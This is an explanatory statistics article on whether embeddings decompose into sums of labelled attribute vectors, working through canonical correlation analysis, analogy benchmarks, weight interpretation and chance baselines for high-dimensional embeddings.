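# Testing whether embeddings are sums of known attributes: canonical correlation analysis and additive reconstruction

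## Embeddings, attributes and the additive claim

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to an item such as a word, a sentence, an image or a user of a website. All items of a kind get lists of the same length, so each item is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and the distances and angles between points carry information about the items. Word2vec, a program that researchers at Google released in 2013, typically gives each word 300 numbers, which it learns from text by predicting which words occur near each other. "Doctor" and "nurse" end up close together because both tend to occur near words like "hospital" and "patient". A film recommender can similarly learn embeddings of its viewers from their ratings.

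The numbers in an embedding are convenient for software, but nobody can look at the 117th coordinate of "king" and say what it records. It may not record anything in particular. Rotating the whole cloud of points changes the coordinates but preserves every distance and angle, so the axes are largely an accident of training. People who want to know what an embedding contains therefore try to restate it in terms of attributes, which are properties that humans have named and labelled, such as a word ending in "-ness", a sentence mentioning a theatre, or a viewer being under eighteen.

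Xu, Guo and Cristianini (2023), in *On Compositionality in Data Embedding*, give several reasons for wanting such a breakdown, including detecting unwanted bias and explaining decisions based on embeddings. Privacy is perhaps the most concrete reason. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *EXTRACT*, trained embeddings of film viewers only on their ratings and found traces of gender, age and occupation. A company that stores such vectors is therefore storing demographic information that it never gave the model. If the gender part can be written as a known vector, someone can try to subtract it.

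There is also a scientific reason. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "eco-friendly transport", a phrase people can understand from its parts even if they have never seen it. If embeddings also consist of parts, those parts should predict the embedding of a new combination, and we can test that prediction.

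### Two tables and a sum

The test starts from two tables with one row per item. The attribute matrix $A$ holds the labels, usually 1 for present and 0 for absent. The embedding matrix $U$ holds the embeddings. Here both stand side by side for four words, with invented numbers and only two coordinates:

| Item | A: person | A: royal | A: female | U: coordinate 1 | U: coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
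| man | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| woman | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| king | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| queen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

According to the additive model, each attribute has one fixed vector, and an item's embedding is close to the sum of the vectors for its attributes. Let the vector for "person" be (1, 2), for "royal" (4, 1) and for "female" (1, 3). "King" is a person and royal, so the model predicts (1, 2) + (4, 1) = (5, 3), which equals its actual embedding. "Queen" has all three attributes, so the model predicts (6, 6), which is close to its actual embedding of (6.2, 5.8).

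In symbols, write $u_i$ for the embedding of item $i$, $a_{ij}$ for its label on attribute $j$, and $x_j$ for the vector of attribute $j$. The model is

$$u_i \approx \sum_{j} a_{ij}\, x_j .$$

Each label acts as a switch: a 1 lets the attribute's vector into the sum and a 0 keeps it out. Stacking the attribute vectors as the rows of a third matrix $X$ turns the statement for all items at once into

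$$U \approx AX .$$

For $q$ items, $n$ attributes and $m$ coordinates, $A$ is a $q \times n$ matrix, $X$ is $n \times m$ and $U$ is $q \times m$. The analyst knows $A$ and $U$ and finds $X$ by ordinary least squares.

The additive claim requires each attribute to have a fixed vector, so the vector for "royal" must be the same in "king" and "queen". If royalty shifted the embedding in one direction for women and another for men, the embedding would contain an interaction, a part that depends on the combination of attributes rather than on each separately. No single "royal" vector could reproduce it. Language has many likely cases of interaction, such as "hot dog", whose usual meaning is not the sum of the meanings of "hot" and "dog".

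Real tables have the same form but are larger. For words, Guo and colleagues took their labels from MorphoLex, a database that splits English words into roots and affixes, and one of their tables has 15,342 words and 81 suffixes. The row for "weightiest" has a 1 under "t", "y" and "est"; the row for "weightlessly" has a 1 under "t", "less" and "ly". The "t" apparently appears because the database treats "weight" as "weigh" plus a suffix. Few English speakers would think to split "weight" this way, which shows that $A$ records someone's decisions about what the parts are.

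### Variance, correlation and cosine similarity

Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. In the table above, the first coordinate has a variance of about 4.5 and the second about 2.3, so the total variance of the embeddings is about 6.8. A sum of attribute vectors can reproduce more or less of that total.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two columns of numbers follow a straight line. For columns $a$ and $b$ with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ it is

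$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}},$$

which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. The "royal" column and the first coordinate correlate at 0.97.

Cosine similarity compares two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and it ignores length. "Man" and "woman" in the table have a cosine of 0.997 even though the vector for "woman" is more than twice as long. Unlike correlation, cosine does not subtract a mean first, so if all embeddings share a large common component, any two of them will have a cosine near 1 even if they are unrelated.

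### The king and queen example

Interest in adding word vectors goes back to a famous example in which the word nearest to "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is "queen". The additive model predicts this because subtracting "man" from "king" leaves only the "royal" vector, and adding that to "woman" gives a royal female person. In the toy table the result is (6, 6), which is close to "queen". The analogy can therefore be seen as a test of $U \approx AX$ on four rows.

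Four rows are not many, and somebody chose them. Church (2016), in *Word2Vec*, reran the example with vectors trained on Google News. "Queen" did come first, with a score of 0.71. Behind it came "monarch", "princess", "crown prince", "prince" and "kings", and by Church's count only two of the top ten candidates were feminine and singular. (The count puts "queen consort" down as masculine, which looks like a slip. Three would be fairer, and still not many.)

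Accuracy varied widely across families of analogies. Word2vec's first choice was right 91% of the time for comparatives (young is to younger as wide is to wider) and 90% for plurals, but 43% for opposites, 35% for currencies, 29% for turning adjectives into adverbs ("usual" to "usually") and 1% for 190 questions adapted from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The adverb result is a problem for the claim that word vectors are additive, because "-ly" is about as regular an attribute as any in English.

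Guo and colleagues summarize this criticism by saying that such findings are often "cherry-picked". Church does not use that word, and the complaint in the column is more specific and, if anything, more serious. The standard test set of 19,544 analogies uses only 905 different words, and every one of them appears in at least two of the four positions. Church wrote a program that exploited this pattern and scored 98.7%, an approach Church calls cheating. A test set supports a general conclusion only if it is a random sample of the cases the conclusion is about, and this one was not. The selection therefore affects the whole benchmark as well as the showpiece example. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2016 comparison that supports this point, in which GloVe, another widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on earlier analogy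 tests but less than 30% on a larger one called BATS.

There is now a fairly good explanation for the analogies that do work. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes and assumes that each attribute affects which words it occurs with independently of the others. Under this assumption, the ratio of how often two words occur together to how often they would do so by chance is a product with one factor per attribute. The logarithm of that ratio is then a sum with one term per attribute, and methods such as GloVe build their vectors from roughly that logarithm. The paper shows that every coordinate of the resulting embedding is a constant plus a weighted sum of the attributes. This is the additive model, with the constant in the role of the "person" column above, and under the paper's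 idealised assumptions the king and queen sum holds exactly.

They also show that the additive structure can fail when vectors are built from the raw ratio, without the logarithm. With enough dimensions, these vectors start to include products of attributes, which are interactions. On Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the logarithmic version did better at analogies, as the theory predicts. The weak point is the independence assumption, which real words surely violate to some degree. A handful of analogies cannot establish how far they violate it, but it can help to label a large number of items first and then test the sum on all of them.

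### Reading an attribute off, and building an embedding up

Suppose the items are film viewers and one column of $A$ marks the women. That attribute has linear decodability if some weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates recovers the column. Additive compositionality goes in the other direction, from labels to embeddings. It holds if each viewer's embedding is a sum of attribute vectors, one for gender, one for age group and so on. It is easy to mistake evidence for one property as evidence for the other.

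An attribute can be easy to read off embeddings that sums of attribute vectors approximate poorly. Suppose one of 300 coordinates tracks gender perfectly, while the other 299 follow tastes in film that nobody has labelled. Gender is easy to read off, but knowing that a viewer is a woman barely narrows down where her embedding lies, and a sum of attribute vectors would leave nearly all of it unexplained. Embeddings can also be exact sums of attribute vectors even when some attributes can't be read off. If two attributes had the same vector, no calculation could tell an item with only one of them from an item with only the other.

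Much of the literature calls all of these "linear structure" without distinguishing them. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that use the term "linear representation hypothesis", 447 of them from 2025 alone, and found that the definitions are inconsistent. They propose a version of decodability, in which a model represents an attribute linearly if a linear function of the embedding predicts the label to within a stated error, for a stated model, layer and dataset. This definition does not require the labelled attributes to account for the rest of the embedding. It also does not require the model to use the attribute, which they treat as a separate claim that needs separate experiments.

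Whether an attribute can be decoded also depends on how it is described. Lee and colleagues cite work by Neel Nanda and others on a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear functions of the model's internal vectors distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. The vectors did contain the information about colour, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can work it out, but a weighted sum could not extract it reliably. *Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between information that is present in an embedding and information that a given class of functions can access. A failed linear test is evidence only that linear functions cannot access the information, which may still be present.

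### How the two-step test came about

The first step began as a way of grading word vectors. In *Evaluation of Word Vector Representations by Subspace Alignment*, Tsvetkov, Faruqui and colleagues (2015) made a table of 4,199 nouns and verbs against 41 broad categories of meaning. Each entry was the proportion of a word's uses in a hand-labelled body of text that fell into that category, so "duck" scored 0.31 as an animal and 0.69 as a verb of motion. They matched each coordinate of the embedding to at most one category, the one it correlated with best, and added up the correlations. The total was a good guide to how useful the vectors were in practice. Across eleven sets of word vectors, it correlated at 0.87 with accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive or negative.

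*Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations* (Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer, 2016) addresses two flaws in the method. The method worked one coordinate at a time, so rotating the embeddings changed the score without changing anything of substance. The score also grew with the number of coordinates. The paper instead uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which takes a weighted sum of each table's columns and chooses the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. Rotating the embeddings doesn't affect the result, which is a single correlation on a fixed scale.

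Earlier work aimed to rank embeddings by quality. A group at the University of Bristol then studied what embeddings are made of. In April 2023, Xu, Guo and Cristianini published two tests for compositionality and tried them on sentences and knowledge graphs, which are networks of items and the relations between them. Two more papers followed that year. *EXTRACT* uses CCA and the equation $AX = U$ to detect private information about film viewers, and *Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding* applies both methods to words and sentences. Both papers shuffle the pairing of items and labels 100 times and test whether the true pairing gives a better result than every shuffled one.

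Guo and colleagues (2025) combine these pieces into a fixed procedure. They first use CCA to measure how strongly the attributes and the embeddings are correlated. In the harder second step, they leave out an item or a whole combination of attributes, fit the attribute vectors on everything else, add up the vectors for the missing case's attributes, and measure how close the sum is to the real embedding.

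## How canonical correlation analysis compares attributes with embeddings

Harold Hotelling introduced canonical correlation analysis (CCA) in 1936 to find what schoolchildren's reading and arithmetic scores had in common (Karakasis and Saad, 2026, *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*). Each child had marks for speed and power in both subjects. CCA forms one weighted sum of the reading marks and another of the arithmetic marks. To test embeddings, we replace the reading marks with the attribute matrix $A$ and the arithmetic marks with the embedding matrix $U$.

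### The calculation

Let $w$ hold one weight per attribute and $v$ one weight per coordinate. Then $Aw$ and $Uv$ are two columns with one number per item, and CCA looks for the weights that make them correlate most:

$$\rho_1=\max_{w,v}\ \operatorname{corr}(Aw,Uv)=\max_{w,v}\ \frac{w^\top S_{AU}\,v}{\sqrt{w^\top S_{AA}\,w}\ \sqrt{v^\top S_{UU}\,v}} .$$

The three $S$ matrices hold covariances. The covariance of two columns is the average product of their deviations from their means, so a column's covariance with itself is its variance. Nobody has to search for the weights by trial and error, because four steps give the exact answer:

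1. Centre both tables by subtracting from each column its mean. A column with the same value in every row, like "person" in the four-word table earlier, turns into zeros and has to go.
2. Compute the covariances among the attributes, $S_{AA}=A^\top A/(q-1)$, among the coordinates, $S_{UU}=U^\top U/(q-1)$, and between the two tables, $S_{AU}=A^\top U/(q-1)$, where $q$ is the number of items.
3. Rescale each table so that its columns are uncorrelated and have variance 1, which statisticians call whitening. This means multiplying $A$ by $S_{AA}^{-1/2}$, the matrix whose square is the inverse of $S_{AA}$, and $U$ by $S_{UU}^{-1/2}$.
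4. Compute the covariance between the two whitened tables, $M=S_{AA}^{-1/2}\,S_{AU}\,S_{UU}^{-1/2}$, and take its singular values. These are the canonical correlations.

Whitening gives every direction on both sides variance 1, so the correlation between two directions equals their covariance. Each singular value of the matrix of covariances between the two sides is then the largest correlation that a pair of directions, one from each side, can achieve while staying perpendicular to the directions in earlier pairs.

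Calculus leads to the same place. At the maximum the derivatives with respect to both sets of weights are zero, which gives $S_{AU}v=\rho S_{AA}w$ and $S_{UA}w=\rho S_{UU}v$, with $S_{UA}$ the transpose of $S_{AU}$. Solving the second equation for $v$ and substituting the result into the first gives

$$S_{AA}^{-1}\,S_{AU}\,S_{UU}^{-1}\,S_{UA}\,w=\rho^2\,w .$$

A $w$ that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of the matrix on the left, so multiplying it by the matrix only scales it. Each eigenvalue $\rho^2$ is the square of a canonical correlation.

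Either route yields a list of correlations, at most as many as the narrower table has columns. The two weighted sums in each pair after the first correlate with each other as strongly as possible while staying uncorrelated with the sums in all earlier pairs. Swapping $A$ and $U$ changes none of the correlations. Wang, Smallwood and colleagues (2018) point out in *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* that this symmetry distinguishes CCA from regression, where it matters which table is used to predict the other.

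### Two attributes and two coordinates

Suppose two attributes $a$ and $b$ take the values +1 and −1, each is positive for half of the items, and they are independent of each other. The embedding has two coordinates,

$$u_1=2a+\text{noise},\qquad u_2=b+\text{noise},$$

where the noise has variance 1 and is unrelated to anything else. The attributes are already white, with variance 1 and covariance 0. The first coordinate has variance $4+1=5$ and the second $1+1=2$. The covariance of $a$ with $u_1$ is 2, that of $b$ with $u_2$ is 1, and the other two are 0. Whitening therefore just divides $u_1$ by $\sqrt5$ and $u_2$ by $\sqrt2$:

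$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2/\sqrt5&0\\0&1/\sqrt2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The canonical correlations are $2/\sqrt5\approx0.894$ and $1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$. A finite sample would usually give slightly higher numbers. We don't need CCA yet, since correlating $a$ with $u_1$ and $b$ with $u_2$ gives the same two values.

Now rotate the embedding by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are $u_1'=(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt2$ and $u_2'=(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$. Each coordinate is now a mixture:

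| Correlation with | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_1'$ | $u_2'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.894 | 0 | 0.756 | 0.756 |
| $b$ | 0 | 0.707 | −0.378 | 0.378 |

No single coordinate now correlates with $a$ above 0.756, and the individual coordinates show almost no sign of $b$. The 2015 method of Tsvetkov and colleagues, which matched each coordinate to its best category, would assign both new coordinates to $a$, and its total would drop from 1.60 to 1.51.

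CCA undoes the damage, because it is free to add coordinates together, and $(u_1'+u_2')/\sqrt2$ is exactly the old $u_1$. The new coordinates each have variance 3.5 and a covariance of 1.5 with each other. Putting these into the eigenvalue equation gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt2&\sqrt2\\-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}&\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix}3.5&1.5\\1.5&3.5\end{pmatrix}^{-1}
\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt2&-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\\\sqrt2&\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\end{pmatrix}
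=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

and the square roots of 0.8 and 0.5 are 0.894 and 0.707 again. Real embeddings arrive in some arbitrary rotation of this kind, with hundreds of coordinates instead of two.

### Correlations as angles

Geometrically, each column is an arrow in a space with one axis per item, so the columns of a table of 6,040 film viewers are arrows in 6,040 dimensions. For centred columns, the correlation of two columns is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The weighted sums of $A$'s columns form a flat subspace, which is a plane if there are two attributes, and the weighted sums of $U$'s columns form another. The first canonical correlation is the cosine of the smallest angle between an arrow in one subspace and an arrow in the other. In the example, the angles for the first and second canonical correlations are 26.6 and 45 degrees.

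Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2025), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, base their account on this picture, which goes back to Camille Jordan in 1875, six decades before Hotelling. Their central theorem is that any two subspaces have sets of perpendicular axes in which each axis of the smaller subspace has one partner in the larger and is perpendicular to all the others. The cosines of the angles between partners are the canonical correlations. A value of 1 means that the two subspaces share a direction, so some weighted sum of attributes equals some weighted sum of embedding coordinates for every item. If all the values are 0, the subspaces are perpendicular.

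*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows how to compute the canonical correlations from the two subspaces. The columns of $Q_A$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace as the columns of $A$, and $Q_U$ is defined the same way for $U$. The canonical correlations are the singular values of $Q_A^\top Q_U$.

### Changes that leave the score alone

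Rotation is one case of a more general rule. Multiply $U$ by any invertible matrix $G$, which may rotate, stretch or skew the cloud of points as long as it doesn't flatten it. For any weights $v$,

$$(UG)(G^{-1}v)=Uv ,$$

so every weighted sum that was available before is still available with different weights, and no new ones have appeared. CCA chooses the best pair from the same collection as before and gets the same correlations. The argument works equally well for $A$. Adding a constant to a column makes no difference either, since centring removes it.

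This invariance is desirable for the labels, because the choice between coding an attribute as 0 and 1 or as −1 and +1 is arbitrary and should not affect the score. It does not hold for recodings that are not invertible. Replacing seven age-band columns with a single number from 1 to 7 keeps only one weighted sum of the seven, so the score can fall, for instance if teenagers and pensioners share a taste that people in their forties lack.

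Ignoring linear changes is more debatable for the embeddings, and researchers who use CCA to compare neural networks have argued about it. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) summarises the dispute. Some researchers argue that linear changes can be ignored because the next layer of a network could undo any of them, so they don't affect what the network can compute. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training is sensitive to scale, that networks trained from different random starts develop similar large directions of variation, and that the distances between items, which depend mostly on those directions, are meaningful. A measure that ignores scale gives the same score to a pair of networks that agree only in their largest directions as to a pair that agree only in their smallest.

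People mostly use embeddings to find near neighbours, and stretching one axis changes which points are neighbours. Multiplying $u_2$ in the example by 10, noise included, leaves the canonical correlations at 0.894 and 0.707 but lowers the explained share (the fraction of the embeddings' total variance that a sum of attribute vectors reproduces) from 71% to 51%. The linearity score therefore does not measure how much of the embedding an attribute accounts for.

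### One attribute, and sets of categories

If $A$ has a single column $a$, there is nothing to weigh on that side, and the task reduces to finding the weighted sum of coordinates that best tracks $a$. Ordinary regression of $a$ on the coordinates does exactly that. The formula becomes

$$\rho^2=\frac{S_{aU}\,S_{UU}^{-1}\,S_{Ua}}{S_{aa}},$$

which is the regression's $R^2$, the share of the variance in $a$ that the coordinates predict. Its square root is the multiple correlation. With a single coordinate as well, it is the ordinary Pearson correlation without its sign. Wang and colleagues note that the t-test and the analysis of variance are special cases of CCA in the same way.

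When $A$ has a column for every category in an exclusive set, its centred columns are linearly dependent. Guo and colleagues describe film viewers by two gender columns and seven age columns. (They say that the table for the linearity test also includes occupation, but gender and age already account for all nine of its columns.) Every viewer has a 1 in exactly one gender column, so the two columns add up to 1, and after centring one is the negative of the other. The seven age columns also add up to 1, so any six determine the seventh. Only seven of the nine centred columns are therefore independent, so there can be at most seven canonical correlations.

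The eigenvalue formula cannot be used here because $S_{AA}$ has no inverse. The redundant combination of columns has zero variance, so whitening would have to divide by zero to give it variance 1. Zhuang, Yang and Cordes (2020), in *A technical review of canonical correlation analysis for neuroscience applications*, require both covariance matrices to be invertible and advise having more observations than variables to ensure this. Having more observations than variables is necessary but not sufficient. The film data have 6,040 viewers and nine columns, yet $S_{AA}$ has no inverse.

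The usual fix is to drop one column from each set of categories. Any column will do, since the remaining columns span the same subspace, but each weight is then relative to the dropped category. Alternatively, a pseudo-inverse inverts only the directions with nonzero variance and leaves the rest at zero, which gives the same correlations without having to choose a column. Labels that are not mutually exclusive, such as suffixes, don't automatically create this problem, but two attributes that always occur together do.

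Near-redundancy is worse because it produces no error message. If two columns differ in only a handful of items, whitening scales up that small difference until it has variance 1, and a few changed labels can alter the result noticeably. Klabunde and colleagues mention ridge CCA as a remedy, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrices. This stabilizes the calculation but lowers the correlations somewhat and makes them depend on the scale of the columns. Another remedy, which *SVCCA* (2017) introduced for neural networks, is to discard the directions with the least variance before running CCA, usually keeping enough to cover 99% of the total. This also makes the result less invariant, since stretching an axis can change which directions are kept.

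### Summarising many correlations

With 81 suffixes and 300 coordinates there can be 81 canonical correlations, and papers differ in how they summarize them. To show why the choice of summary matters, we can add to the two-attribute example a third attribute unrelated to the embedding and a third coordinate that is pure noise. The third canonical correlation is then 0.

| Summary | With $a$ and $b$ | With the unrelated attribute added |
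|---|---|---|
| First correlation | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| Mean | 0.801 | 0.534 |
| Mean square | 0.650 | 0.433 |
| Sum of squares | 1.300 | 1.300 |

The first correlation shows whether the embedding tracks any combination of the attributes. Tsvetkov and colleagues used it alone in 2016 to evaluate word vectors. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure how well the other 80 suffixes fit, so one very regular suffix could produce an excellent score for a table that is otherwise only weakly related to the embeddings.

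The mean uses every correlation, and comparisons of neural networks often use it. *SEIS* (2026), for example, scores how well a network preserves information when its input images are transformed, with a measure equal to the mean canonical correlation. For labelled attributes, an analyst can lower the mean by adding irrelevant columns. The mean square has the same weakness but is easier to interpret. If there are no more attributes than coordinates, it is the average share of variance that the embedding predicts across the whitened attributes, here 0.8 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$. The sum of squares, which statistics packages report as Pillai's trace, doesn't fall when someone adds an irrelevant attribute, but it has no fixed upper limit.

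Kornblith and colleagues also show that the share of the embedding's variance that regression explains is an average of the squared correlations, each weighted by the variance its direction contributes to the embedding. In the example, this is $(5\times0.8+2\times0.5)/7\approx0.714$, the 71% from before. The plain mean of the squares weights both directions equally, so it did not change when $u_2$ grew tenfold.

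Guo and colleagues plot each component's correlation against its number, alongside the same curve for shuffled labels. Their main formula loosely takes "the correlation" of two matrices with several columns each, but their appendix makes clear that each component has its own. The curve seems the best default because, unlike a single number, it shows whether the attributes and the embedding share one strong direction or forty moderate ones. Comparing single numbers across tables of different sizes is also risky, because canonical correlations tend to rise as either table gets more columns.

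### Reading the weights

The size of an attribute's weight in $w$ is often a poor guide to whether the embedding contains that attribute. *Model Building with Multiple Dependent Variables and Constraints* (2011) says that few people used CCA partly because the weights are often "intuitively unacceptable", with the wrong sign or the wrong relative size.

Correlated attributes are the main reason the weights can mislead. Suppose that "student" and "under 25" correlate at 0.9 among film viewers, and that the embedding has a single coordinate, which correlates at 0.6 with "student" and 0.5 with "under 25". If we standardise both attributes, the best weights are proportional to 0.79 for "student" and −0.21 for "under 25". Someone reading the weights would think that young viewers score low on this coordinate, but they score high. The negative weight only means that they score slightly lower than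 their student status would predict. If we swap the coordinate's correlations with the two attributes, the weights also swap and "student" becomes negative, while the canonical correlation stays at 0.61.

*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) traces the same behaviour in regression to the difference between the two columns. When two features correlate at $r$, the variance of their difference is proportional to $1-r$, which is near zero when $r$ is near 1. Fitting the weights involves dividing by this small number, so they can become very large with opposite signs. A safer way to interpret a component is to correlate each attribute with the weighted sum. In the example, this gives 0.99 for "student" and 0.82 for "under 25", both positive, as they should be.

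Weights can mislead even when each attribute has its own counterpart in the embedding. *A Tutorial on Canonical Correlation Methods* (Uurtio, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with 60 simulated items, each with four variables in one set and three in the other. Each of the three is a noisy copy of a different variable among the four, one with its sign reversed. CCA found correlations of 0.99, 0.94 and 0.92. The first pair of weights isolated one variable and its copy almost perfectly, but the second pair mixed all three links, with weights of −0.39, −0.37 and 0.85 on the copies. This is probably because the last two correlations are nearly equal and the variables happened to correlate with each other in such a small sample.

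When two canonical correlations are equal, the weights aren't unique. If the second coordinate in the two-attribute example were $2b$ plus noise, both correlations would be 0.894, and a program could correctly return either $a$ and $b$ or $a+b$ and $a-b$. Bykhovskaya and Gorin show that only the subspace spanned by the tied directions is well defined. Wang and colleagues note that adding or removing a single variable can change the solution considerably, and they advise against using CCA to make strong statements about individual variables.

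The overall sign of the weights is arbitrary, because flipping every weight in both $w$ and $v$ negates both weighted sums and leaves their correlation unchanged. A positive weight on "female" in one run and a negative one in the next may therefore describe the same result. Only the signs of the weights relative to each other within a pair are meaningful, so anyone comparing runs should first fix the overall sign, for example by making the attribute weight with the largest absolute value positive.

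## How high unrelated data would score

CCA picks the weights that give the highest correlation on the items tested, so accidental patterns in those items can raise the correlation. An embedding with 300 coordinates has 300 weights to adjust, and with few enough items, some choice of weights will closely match almost any column of labels. A canonical correlation of 0.8 may therefore mean that the embedding contains the attributes, or only that it has many coordinates relative to the number of items.

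### When the score is exactly 1

The appendix by Guo and colleagues illustrates CCA with 4 users, each with 4 attributes and 3 coordinates. The example shows only the shapes of the matrices and contains no data, but with almost any data of these shapes, every canonical correlation would be 1, even if the attributes were coin flips. The four entries of a centred column add up to zero, so three of them determine the fourth, and all such columns form a three-dimensional space. Three independent centred coordinate columns span that space, so every centred attribute column is exactly a weighted sum of them.

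The same happens with $q$ items whenever the embedding has $q-1$ or more independent coordinates. Wells, Thurimella and Bacallado (2024), in *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis*, show that for any weights $w$ on one table there are weights $v$ on the other with $Uv=Aw$, so the correlation is 1 whatever the columns mean. If the embedding is slightly smaller, some correlations must still equal 1, because subspaces of $n$ and $m$ dimensions inside a space of $q-1$ dimensions have to overlap if $n+m$ exceeds $q-1$. The number of such correlations is the excess, $n+m-(q-1)$. With 2,458 sentences, 47 attributes and 2,420 coordinates, it would be ten.

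Guo and colleagues tested sentence vectors from three models, but did not compute CCA for Llama, a language model from Meta, because of the size of its vectors. Those vectors have 4,096 coordinates and there were only 2,458 sentences, so all 47 correlations would have been 1 for both the true labels and shuffled ones.

### The range for pure noise

With fewer coordinates, noise scores below 1, and the average for one attribute is easy to work out. A centred label column is an arrow in a space of $q-1$ dimensions. Shuffling its entries points it in a new direction, and over all possible shuffles it favours no direction in particular. The embedding covers $m$ of the $q-1$ dimensions, so on average it captures that fraction of the arrow's squared length:

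$$\text{average }\rho^2=\frac{m}{q-1}.$$

With 1,536 coordinates and 2,458 sentences, the squared canonical correlation between the embeddings and a single shuffled label averages 0.625, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.79 even though the label is unrelated to the sentences. The mean squared canonical correlation has the same average under shuffling for any number of attributes up to the number of coordinates.

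The individual correlations spread out around this level, and CCA lists the largest first. Bykhovskaya and Gorin explain that for large tables of unrelated data the squared correlations settle into a fixed shape, the Wachter distribution, which has sharp lower and upper limits. Taking square roots, the limits for the correlations themselves are

$$r_\pm=\left|\sqrt{\frac{m}{q}\left(1-\frac{n}{q}\right)}\ \pm\ \sqrt{\frac{n}{q}\left(1-\frac{m}{q}\right)}\,\right| ,$$

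provided that $n+m$ is less than $q$. In one of their simulations, two tables of random numbers have 500 rows each, with 100 columns in one and 150 in the other. All the true correlations are zero, but the formula puts the measured ones between 0.12 and 0.86.

The next table applies the formula to the designs of Guo and colleagues. The noise ranges are estimated from the sizes of their tables and do not appear in their paper. SBERT is a sentence-embedding model, and the OpenAI vectors come from that company's embedding service. The third row compares word2vec with a second embedding, which they trained on WordNet, a database of relations between words. That embedding's 20 coordinates take the place of attributes.

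| Data | Items | Attributes | Coordinates | Noise correlations | Items per column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film viewers | 6,040 | 9 | 50 | 0.05–0.13 | 102 |
| Words and suffixes | 15,342 | 81 | 300 | 0.07–0.21 | 40 |
| Words and WordNet | 25,781 | 20 | 300 | 0.08–0.14 | 81 |
| Sentences, SBERT | 2,458 | 47 | 384 | 0.26–0.52 | 5.7 |
| Sentences, OpenAI | 2,458 | 47 | 1,536 | 0.70–0.87 | 1.6 |
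| Sentences, Llama | 2,458 | 47 | 4,096 | 1 | 0.6 |

The same labels on the same sentences can thus score 0.52 or 0.87 by chance, depending only on how many dimensions the embeddings have. Ranking sentence models by their first canonical correlation would mostly rank them by number of dimensions. Dividing each correlation by its noise level does not fix this. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the ratio can reach 1.9 for SBERT but only 1.15 for OpenAI.

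These numbers are approximate. The formula is meant for large tables, but the viewers' table has only nine columns. Only seven of those are independent, and counting seven instead of nine lowers the ceiling to about 0.12. The basic theory also assumes normally distributed data. Bykhovskaya and Gorin note that it extends well beyond that, but a column for a suffix that occurs in ten of 15,342 words is very far from normally distributed. The first noise correlation also varies from sample to sample, by around 0.01 for the SBERT design.

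Guo and colleagues report that, for film viewers, the true correlations in the early components were about three times the shuffled ones. If the shuffled correlations started near 0.13, the first true correlation was around 0.4. That is far above noise, but it means the best combination of gender and age shares only about 16% of its variance with the best combination of coordinates.

### A real correlation plus noise

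Noise also inflates correlations that are real. Suppose the embedding truly predicts a share $\rho^2$ of the variance of one attribute. The remaining $1-\rho^2$ is noise as far as the embedding is concerned, and the fit captures its usual fraction of that too:

$$\text{measured }\rho^2\approx\rho^2+(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{m}{q-1}.$$

A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.51 in the design for film viewers, 0.61 with SBERT and 0.85 with the OpenAI vectors. A measured 0.90 with the OpenAI vectors corresponds to a true correlation of roughly 0.70. This conversion uses the same correction as adjusted $R^2$. Having many attributes inflates the first correlation more, because CCA also optimizes over combinations of attributes.

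### Shuffling the labels

Instead of relying on a formula, an analyst can measure the noise level directly with a permutation test:

1. Run CCA on the true pairing of $A$ and $U$ and record the first correlation.
2. Shuffle the rows of $A$, so that each item gets some other item's labels, and run CCA again.
3. Repeat the second step $N$ times and count the number of times $b$ that a shuffled score equals or beats the true one.
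4. Compute the p-value, $p=(b+1)/(N+1)$.

The scores from step 2 are the permuted baseline. Shuffling breaks only the match between labels and items. It keeps the number of coordinates, the rarity of each attribute and the overlaps between attributes, so the baseline includes the same kind of overfitting that the formula estimates.

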